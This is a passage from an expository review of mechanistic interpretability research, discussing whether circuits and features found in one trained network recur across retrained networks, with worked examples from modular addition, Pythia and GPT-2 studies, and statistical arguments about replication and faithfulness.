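Addition modulo 113 wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does it. The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$. Here $\omega = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which takes only products of sines and cosines:

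$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\,\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

The network scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c+\sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c=\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Using several frequencies widens the margin, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is usually far off at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 2.59.

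There are 56 frequencies to choose from, since $k$ and $113-k$ trace the same circle in opposite directions. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, list the five strongest frequencies in the embeddings of six retrained networks:

| Run | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 23, 35, 39 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 15, 27, 38 |
| 3 | 9, 18, 27, 53, 55 |
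| 4 | 11, 25, 32, 40, 49 |
| 5 | 9, 34, 37, 38, 55 |
| 6 | 7, 11, 35, 41, 43 |

Eight of the 15 pairs of runs share no frequencies, six share one, and one shares two. The mean Jaccard index is 0.061, compared with an expected 0.051 for random sets of five. Matching errors can't explain the low score, because a frequency, unlike a head number, has the same mathematical meaning in every network.

The symmetry of the task explains the low index. Multiplying every number by the same factor modulo 113 turns correct sums into other correct sums and changes one frequency into another. Because 113 is prime, some factor converts any frequency into any other. A new network starts with random embeddings, so only its particular initial weights and training examples favour one frequency over another. The low index therefore reflects a setting of the algorithm that can vary between training runs.

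The list alone doesn't prove that all six networks use the trigonometric method. Fuentes and colleagues measured how far each network's MLP departs from the ideal multiplication, on a scale where 0 is exact and a random map has a median of 1. For 22 of the 30 frequencies the median was between 0.30 and 0.45, but for four it was above 0.90. Some of these outliers may be frequencies that the embedding contains but the network hardly uses, like frequency 31 in the original network, which has a median of 1.22. If so, the comparison between the lists partly compares irrelevant frequencies.

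According to Fuentes and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that different settings and initial weights could change the algorithm a network learns, not just its frequencies. They used the name Clock for the method described above and Pizza for an alternative that works from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. In 2026, however, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that Clock and Pizza networks have equivalent representations, and concluded that both implement the same algorithm. Whether two networks count as running different algorithms can thus depend on how detailed the description is.

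### Low-dimensional cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, sets components aside and looks for a small subspace of a layer's activations that carries the whole task. A direction belongs in this subspace, or core, if the activations vary along it and the output responds to it. Let the rows of $H$ be the activations on many inputs, with their mean subtracted, and let the rows of $J$ be the gradients of the outputs with respect to those activations. The method factorizes the product of the two,

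$$HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

and takes the span of $H^{\top}U_r$ as the core, where $U_r$ holds the $r$ leading columns of $U$. Two ablations then test the core. The network should still do the task when only the core remains, and it should fall to chance when only the core is missing.

The simplest experiment used three one-layer transformers that predict a sequence with four states. At each step, the sequence stays in its current state with probability 0.75 or moves to the next with probability 0.25. In each network, three of the 64 dimensions were enough to match the full network's accuracy of 0.748. Without this core, accuracy fell to about 0.25, which is chance.

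The three cores point in unrelated directions. Their overlap, measured by the squared cosines between the subspaces, was about 0.03, while random three-dimensional subspaces would average 0.047. To compare what the cores encode, Schiffman used canonical correlation analysis. It finds the pair of directions, one from each core, whose values correlate most strongly across the same inputs, then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. For each pair of networks, the first two correlations were 0.999 and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96.

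The two perfect-looking correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because random three-dimensional subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two in a follow-up with 12 networks. The gap between the cores and random subspaces was wide only on the third, at 0.95 versus 0.16.

The cores can also be compared without aligning them. If $z_t$ is the state of the core at step $t$, one can fit a matrix $A$ so that $z_{t+1}\approx Az_t$. Describing the core in other coordinates changes $A$ to $MAM^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues in all three networks were close to those of the sequence itself, $0.75\pm0.25i$ and 0.5. This match reveals little about how the networks work, because if a core simply records the latest state, the statistics of the sequence determine the eigenvalues of the fitted matrix, however the network produced the record. The experiment is good evidence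 that the networks encode the same information and depend on it. This is a stronger result than the recurring subspaces of unstable features, which came from dictionaries trained on a single network.

Modular addition is a harder test. Schiffman trained three two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 and fitted a matrix that maps the core's average state for each answer to its average state for the next answer. In all three networks, its eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle just as accuracy on unseen sums jumped, which means adding 1 had become a rotation. The rotation angles, which correspond to frequencies, differed between networks. Schiffman treats this result, along with work by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) on networks that learn group operations, as a case of the same function with a different structure.

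With further training under weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Two such networks would have a Jaccard index near 1 just because each uses almost every frequency. The rotation test also becomes easier to pass. The averages for 53 answers span at most 52 dimensions. In a core nearly that large, some matrix will move each average close to the next almost regardless of what the network computes. Fitting the matrix on some answers and testing it on others guards against this. Schiffman reports such held-out fits, but the frequency counts come from fits to all the answers.

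The same method finds cores for indirect object identification in six language models, including GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each model has one core at the repeated name and another at the last token, and a fitted matrix predicts how changing the first core changes the second. Schiffman used linear maps fitted on half of the prompts to transfer this matrix from one model to another, then tested it on the other half. On average, the transferred matrix explained 60% of the change in the target model's second core, compared with 77% for the target's own matrix and about 0% for a map fitted to shuffled prompts. The steps from the repeated name to the answer therefore seem similar across model families. But none of these models is a retrained copy of another, so the experiment doesn't measure variation between seeds.

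### Rotating one residual stream onto another

The cores may point in unrelated directions because nothing in training fixes the directions of the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream, and adjusting every weight that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tests whether a single rotation accounts for the difference between training runs. If $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the centred activations of two networks on the same texts, the best rotation is

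$$R=\arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\lVert A_NO-A_0\rVert_F$$

This has an exact solution, $R=UV^{\top}$, where $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_N^{\top}A_0$. A rotation can't stretch or squeeze the data, so it is a stricter alignment than a general linear map.

The main experiment applied a sparse autoencoder trained on one run of Pythia-70m to the activations of eight other runs. It measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean. Without rotation, explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer on. With rotation, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, since their average distance from no rotation was 31.99 and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give 32.00.

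Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features match, though. In a small network trained to track nested brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while rotated activations from another run scored 0.98 to 0.99. Most of the score can therefore come from matching the mean and covariance. A more direct check is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, but many still had no clear counterpart.

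*Polymorphism Is Rotation* also compares the effects of ablation in five runs of the bracket network that shared their input and output weights. It aligns the weights of the other four runs with those of a reference run, then uses the effect of removing each of the reference's ten components to predict the effect in each other run. The correlations were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52, far below the 0.99 set in advance as the standard for success, even though the runs behaved almost identically.

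In circuit terms, these figures are between-run correlations of importance vectors. The experiment aligned weights rather than activations, but a better rotation would not have raised the correlations, because rotating the residual stream does not change the effect of removing a head. Only a different pairing of heads could have changed them. The network has two layers of four heads, which allows 576 pairings, and the search may have missed the right one. Each correlation is also imprecise because it covers only ten components. The result still shows that two networks can match closely in behaviour and in the geometry of their activations, yet differ in the estimated importance of their components.

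### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks implement the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They cannot list all of these networks, so they generate a sample by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact.

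Their procedure resembles the comparison of within-run and between-run agreement. In each round, it creates a variant of network 1 and checks whether network 1's representations are at least as close to the variant's as to network 2's. It then does the same starting from network 2. Closeness here means how well a linear map can predict one set of representations from the other. If $s$ is the number of times the network's own variant wins over $n$ rounds, the score, called congruity, is

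$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

If the variant always wins, $s=2n$ and the score is 0. If the variant wins half the time, the other network is no easier to tell apart than a variant, and the score is 1.

To calibrate the score on cases where the right answer was known, Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions to the problem of deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. They built 100 networks for each solution, with varied architectures and weights. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

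Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which fits those findings. But the score may also partly reflect the families' different training data and architecture. When Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, general next-word prediction and naming parts of speech, congruity was 0.48. The two experiments used different texts and procedures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the score mainly tracks the algorithm, it is odd that two tasks in one model scored higher than one task across the two families.

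Their theory points to a related difficulty. Leaving out error terms, they prove that

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two interpretations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the networks' representations, and each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. If retraining can implement one algorithm in very different ways, the $\kappa$ terms are large and similar representations guarantee little.

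Applying congruity to retrained networks would also require finding a circuit in each one, because the variants come from changing the parts of the network outside the circuit. If the extracted circuit were incomplete, some variants would have a damaged algorithm. The language models tested did not include retrained copies, so it is unknown how high two copies of one model trained from different seeds would score.

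### Different circuits within one network

A more direct test is to run different circuits on the same inputs and see whether they do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC on three samples of prompts from each of these five conditions gave 15 circuits per model.

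| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits differ considerably in their edges but work almost as well on each other's inputs as on their own. Edges that appeared in only one condition had an accuracy of 0% alone. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all conditions, the gain in accuracy on other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the condition they came from. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's performance. The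 circuits therefore differ mostly in edges that can replace one another.

This result depends on removing every edge outside the circuit. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, which restores edges that the search had discarded. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring them raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. Under this more lenient test, circuits can look interchangeable because of edges that are not part of them.

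The circuits are not fully interchangeable either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare ones. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they got right 78% to 93% of the time. Circuits with accuracies of 88% to 96% would agree 79% to 92% of the time by chance, so this agreement is no better evidence of a shared mechanism than the near-zero kappa between Mahale's circuits.

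Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But once a layer has written the answer into the stream, this swap would succeed regardless of how the network found the answer. The positive control is more persuasive. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests detected a difference in function in these networks.

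These results don't establish whether separately trained networks work alike. All the circuits for one Pythia model are subsets of the same weights, so running one of them on new prompts tests those weights again. A retrained network could have its own set of interchangeable circuits and still use a different algorithm. The study does give a ceiling for comparisons between training runs, which for Pythia-1.4B is a Jaccard index of only 0.385.

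The equivalent test between networks would transfer part of one network's computation into another and check the output. The cross-ablation of the six 51-million-parameter models only removed heads by index number and transferred nothing. A transfer requires aligning the two networks' activations.

### When an alignment is too flexible

A flexible enough alignment will produce agreement between any two networks. A permutation only reorders components and a rotation only turns the space, but a general linear map can also stretch some directions and suppress others. A linear map from 768 dimensions can exactly reproduce any set of values on 200 prompts if the activations on those prompts are linearly independent. Nonlinear maps are even more flexible. Sun and Toneva cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild assumptions, any circuit counts as an implementation of any algorithm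 if every possible alignment is allowed.

Scoring the alignment on held-out prompts and repeating the fit with shuffled prompts remove the simplest kinds of false agreement. Both checks are also used for matched components, and Schiffman's transfer between language models passed both.

Shuffling can't rule out agreement on information that both networks contain but neither uses. Schiffman ran canonical correlation analysis on the full activations of the four-state networks instead of the cores and found well-correlated directions that were neither sufficient nor necessary for the task. The alignment therefore has to pass a causal test. A researcher can fit the map on ordinary activations, use it to carry a state from network A into network B on new prompts, and check whether B gives the answer that A's state implies. Random subspaces of the same size should fail this test, as should a state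 taken from a layer before A has computed anything about the answer.

The comparison also needs a pair of networks that solve the task in ways known to differ, like the sorting and counting networks. If that pair scores as high as two training runs of one model, the test can't distinguish algorithms. The core and rotation experiments include no such pair, so it is unclear how much agreement they would find between networks that compute the same answers differently.

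## What low agreement implies for a mechanistic claim

Low agreement between training runs can refute some claims about a circuit and have almost no bearing on others, depending on how many networks the claim covers. The claim that certain heads perform a certain function in a particular network covers only that network. The claim that networks trained a certain way develop such a circuit covers every run of that training procedure. The claim that any network that solves the task uses a certain algorithm covers all such networks, including those nobody has trained yet.

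### One network

He et al. found that indirect object identification depended on a different pair of heads in each of five GPT-2 training runs. This variation doesn't undermine the finding for any single network, because anyone can repeat the intervention on that network.

Low between-run agreement can still weaken a claim about one network indirectly, if there was reason to expect a real circuit to recur. Suppose a circuit has a 50% chance of being real, and a spurious circuit has a 5% chance of seeming to recur in a second run. If real circuits recur 60% of the time, failing to find this one again lowers the probability that it is real from 50% to 30%. If real circuits recur only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 49%. A failed replication is therefore weaker evidence against the original circuit when real circuits vary more between training runs.

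Low within-run agreement threatens a mechanistic claim more directly, because it means a second analysis of the same network would probably have produced a different circuit.

### Every run, and every network

A claim about a training procedure is statistical, so it needs to include how often the procedure produces the circuit. If the circuit appears in five runs out of five, the procedure could still fail to produce it up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. If it appears in 50 out of 50, that limit falls to 6%.

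"Trained this way" also needs a definition, because a new seed changes several things at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied the initial weights, data order and dropout one at a time, with 100 classifiers for each. Changing the initial weights often caused more disagreement in predictions than changing the data order or dropout. On tabular data, it also generally led to the least agreement about which input features mattered. Apicella and colleagues caution that agreement on input features doesn't support causal claims about internal mechanisms, but the same design could show which source of randomness changes a circuit.

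Low agreement refutes a claim about the training procedure only at the level of detail that researchers measured. If heads match poorly between runs, this refutes the claim that the runs develop corresponding heads. It only weakens the claim that they develop the same algorithm, because shared heads would have been evidence for that claim, but different heads can do the same job. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes a looser form of universality, in which features and circuits recur only up to a rotation of the residual stream. Researchers can test this version by checking whether tools based on activations transfer between runs better than tools based on removing components, as it implies. It is also less useful, because a researcher who knows that two networks match after a rotation still doesn't know which heads to ablate in the second one.

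One network can refute a claim about every network that solves a task, if it uses a different algorithm and not just different parts. The Clock and Pizza networks for modular addition seemed to provide such a counterexample until researchers found that their representations were equivalent. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that if small networks shared nothing, a large language model might contain many disjoint circuits for a single task, and the search for general principles might be hopeless. Agreement among runs of one architecture can't establish a claim about every network, because the runs also share their data and optimizer.

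Researchers sometimes use a circuit to make claims about the subject of the training data, not just about networks. Bali and colleagues warn that a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease is not a definitive account of the disease unless it recurs across random initializations, since it may be entirely spurious. Recurrence is necessary but not sufficient, because if most of the patients with the disease came from one hospital, every run could learn to recognize the hospital.

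### Reading the measurements together

In this table, within-run agreement is "high" if it is well above chance, and between-run agreement is "high" or "low" relative to the within-run score. Filling in the third column requires a functional test, such as transferring a state from one network into the other.

| Within-run agreement | Between-run agreement | Same computation? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
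| Low | No lower than within-run | Untested | The comparison detects no difference between the networks, but it would have missed most differences. |
| High | Low | Untested | The list of components doesn't recur. Whether the algorithm does is open. |
| High | Low | Yes | The training procedure produces the same algorithm in different parts. |
| High | Low | No | The runs solve the task differently, which refutes the claim about any network. Each circuit may still be right about its own network. |
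| High | High | Untested | Either the circuit recurs or the method has the same bias in every run. |
| High | High | Yes | The evidence supports the claim for this architecture and training procedure, but not for every network. |
| High | High | No | The runs use similar parts for different algorithms, or the shared parts serve many tasks. |

A further complication affects every row with low between-run agreement. The extraction may be choosing one circuit from several that the network contains.

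### Several circuits in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer on every input with the rest of the network removed. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

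They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings onto the network in total.

Other seeds and sizes gave similar results. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. These counts probably exaggerate the variety. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a separate circuit, and two binary inputs allow only four cases, which leaves many ways to label a neuron's activity. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

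The problem also occurs beyond XOR. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear at scale.

Repeated extraction from one network can fail to reveal that it contains more than one sufficient circuit. Suppose a network has two circuits that share no components, each sufficient for the task, and a deterministic method returns whichever scores slightly higher. The method will return the same circuit every time, so agreement within that training run is 1. A second training run could produce both circuits with their ranking reversed, and the Jaccard index between the two extracted circuits would be 0. If which circuit scores higher is effectively random in each network,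 the average index over many pairs of networks is 0.5, even though every network contains the same two circuits. With $m$ such circuits, the average is $1/m$. An exhaustive search for sufficient sets, like the one He and colleagues ran over single heads and pairs, avoids the problem but is practical only for very small circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a component's effect from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. For a fixed intervention and set of prompts, the effect has a single correct value. The mechanism may not have a single correct location, because several pathways can each be enough to produce the behaviour. A rank correlation of component effects therefore compares well-defined quantities, but a Jaccard index may compare two arbitrary choices of circuit.

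### One ranking for every run

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related limit for rankings of input features. Their example is a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, so that retraining can change which one ranks first. If $\varphi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, they want a ranking to have three properties:

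- **Faithful:** it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** it puts one member of every pair above the other.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in the same correlated group, there is a model in which $j$ is more important and another in which $k$ is. Under that assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

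A complete ranking has to put one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps that order for every model, including the one in which $k$ is more important, so it is not faithful to that model.

Correlation between the features matters only as a reason to expect such reversals. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike, each should rank higher in half of the runs. Caraker and colleagues' argument requires the features to be interchangeable as well as correlated, although they call reversals inevitable under any correlation. If income outranks the debt ratio in every run, their theorem doesn't apply to that pair, however strong the correlation. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, so reversals are common in practice.

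Applying the theorem to circuits requires matched components. For raw head numbers it holds trivially, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

After matching, the theorem applies if two heads swap places in the importance ranking between runs by more than the within-run noise, and if the matching doesn't depend on the importance scores. If a researcher matches name movers by importance rank, those heads can never swap places.

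The theorem also does not determine how low agreement will be. Suppose 144 heads fall into 12 groups of 12, the groups keep their order in every run, and the order within each group is random. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete, yet the Spearman correlation between two runs averages 0.993. Circuits made of each run's top six heads would agree much less, with an average Jaccard index of 0.35, because all six heads come from the same shuffled group.

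Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over independently trained models and letting interchangeable features tie, which gives up completeness. To order a pair reliably, they estimate that the number of models should be at least

$$M_{\min} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between the two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If the standard deviation is twice the average difference, this gives 11 runs. The same calculation would work for matched heads, and 11 is already more than the five GPT-2-sized runs that Bali and colleagues trained for each configuration.

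An average over runs describes the training procedure but may not describe any particular network. If half the runs rely only on head A and the other half only on head B, the two heads get equal average importance, even though no run uses both. Caraker and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a goal for explaining one model and stability as a goal for explaining a class of models.

### Replication or faithfulness

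Researchers disagree about which of these goals should come first. Bali and colleagues regard consistency across training runs as a prerequisite for using circuits to oversee AI systems at scale, because a circuit seen in one run may be an accident of that run. Biderman and colleagues have a more scientific concern. An account of the training process, unlike an account of one set of weights, can apply to every model the process produces. They argue that without systematic studies of variation, researchers don't know whether they are describing something fundamental or an implementation detail.

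Others define the goal in terms of a single model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. By this standard, a circuit that exists in only one network can be a perfect explanation of that network. An auditor of a deployed model also needs this standard, because an average over 50 retrained copies could miss a dangerous mechanism that arose only in the deployed network.

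*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting faithfulness ahead of consistency. Its method splits the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces. The pieces are trained so that removing any combination of those an input doesn't need, even the most damaging combination, has little effect on the output.

When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same network again with a new seed, the directions of the pieces had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to their closest counterparts. Transcoders, which imitate each MLP layer using sparse features, scored 0.81 when trained one layer at a time. Yet the decomposition reproduced the model's output better than the transcoders did for a given level of sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions. They still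 want consistency, other things being equal, but think faithfulness is probably closer to the real aim.

This is a good reason not to choose a method just because its results are repeatable. It is weaker evidence about replication across networks, because the new seeds changed only the decomposition, not the language model.

Much of the dispute comes from the two sides asking different questions. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar confusion in research on which training examples cause a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate how much each example contributed to one particular model. Both questions are legitimate, but their answers can differ.

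Disagreement between analyses of the deployed model, like the conflicting circuits Mahale found in GPT-2 small, is a bigger problem for an auditor than disagreement between training runs. Replication across runs matters once the developer retrains the model. If the circuits are known to recur, some of the old audit may carry over. Otherwise, the auditor has to start again.

### Agreement without a mechanism

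A successful replication is strong evidence that a circuit is real only if spurious circuits rarely recur. In the earlier example, where real circuits recur 60% of the time and spurious ones 5%, finding a circuit again raises the probability that it is real from 50% to 92%. If a bias in the method makes spurious circuits recur 60% of the time too, the probability stays at 50%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons.

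Interpretability has similar results. Maps of the pixels that matter to an image model can look plausible even after the model's weights are randomized, and sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict the review's sentiment from the activations with some success. The classifier probably used information about the input words, which even an untrained network passes on.

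Replication wouldn't expose this mistake, because a second random network would pass on much the same information. Circuit comparisons have a similar weakness, because runs usually share the same prompts, architecture and software, and any of these can bias the extraction towards the same components.

Méloux and colleagues propose applying each method to a network with randomized weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. In their tests on classifiers trained to read information from activations, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. For circuits, this would mean extracting them from several untrained networks and measuring their agreement. If untrained pairs had a Jaccard index of 0.30 and trained pairs 0.35, learning would explain little of the agreement.

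The paper calls passing this test "a very low bar". An untrained network has no general-purpose components, so overlap between tasks is still the more demanding baseline.

### Fixing the concepts before training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models. They propose building a shared vocabulary into training. For their model, Steerling-8B, they compiled more than 33,000 named concepts in advance and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. A concept module between the transformer and the output layer then splits the score of each possible token $y$ into an exact sum:

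$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't explain. A named concept such as "Mediterranean cuisine" has the same label in every training run, so researchers could compare the importance of named concepts across runs without matching. Weight decay raised the stability of attention heads in Bali and colleagues' experiments, but it is a milder constraint and doesn't remove the need for matching.

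Two runs with a shared vocabulary of concepts can still disagree, because they can give the same concepts different weights. The impossibility theorem applies more naturally to named concepts than to heads. When two concepts usually occur together, such as state elections and ranked-choice voting, the first could matter more in one run and the second in another. Training the model several times and correlating the concept contributions across runs would show how often this happens.

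The labels can also be incomplete. A unit labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, a problem that Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. Each prediction can use up to 32 named concepts and up to 128 unnamed ones that the model learns during training, and the unnamed ones would still need matching between runs. Together, the named and unnamed concepts accounted for about 85% of the output after pretraining and 89% after instruction tuning. But the measure of overlap between them nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.55 to 2.86, so the named concepts became less cleanly separated from the unnamed ones.

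The loss of capability from adding the concept module is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks before instruction tuning, against 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B and 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B, but both LLaMA models used more training compute. In controlled comparisons at smaller scales, the module caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant as compute increased.

The main limitation for claims about circuits is that the module comes after the transformer, so the attention heads and MLPs that compute the concepts are as free to vary as before. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make every neuron and head understandable. Two runs could agree perfectly on which concepts produced an answer and still have a Jaccard index of 0 for the heads that computed them. Fixed concepts therefore support claims about what an output depends on better than claims about how the network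 computes it. They help least with a mechanism that nobody thought to name, which would end up among the unnamed concepts or in the unexplained remainder.
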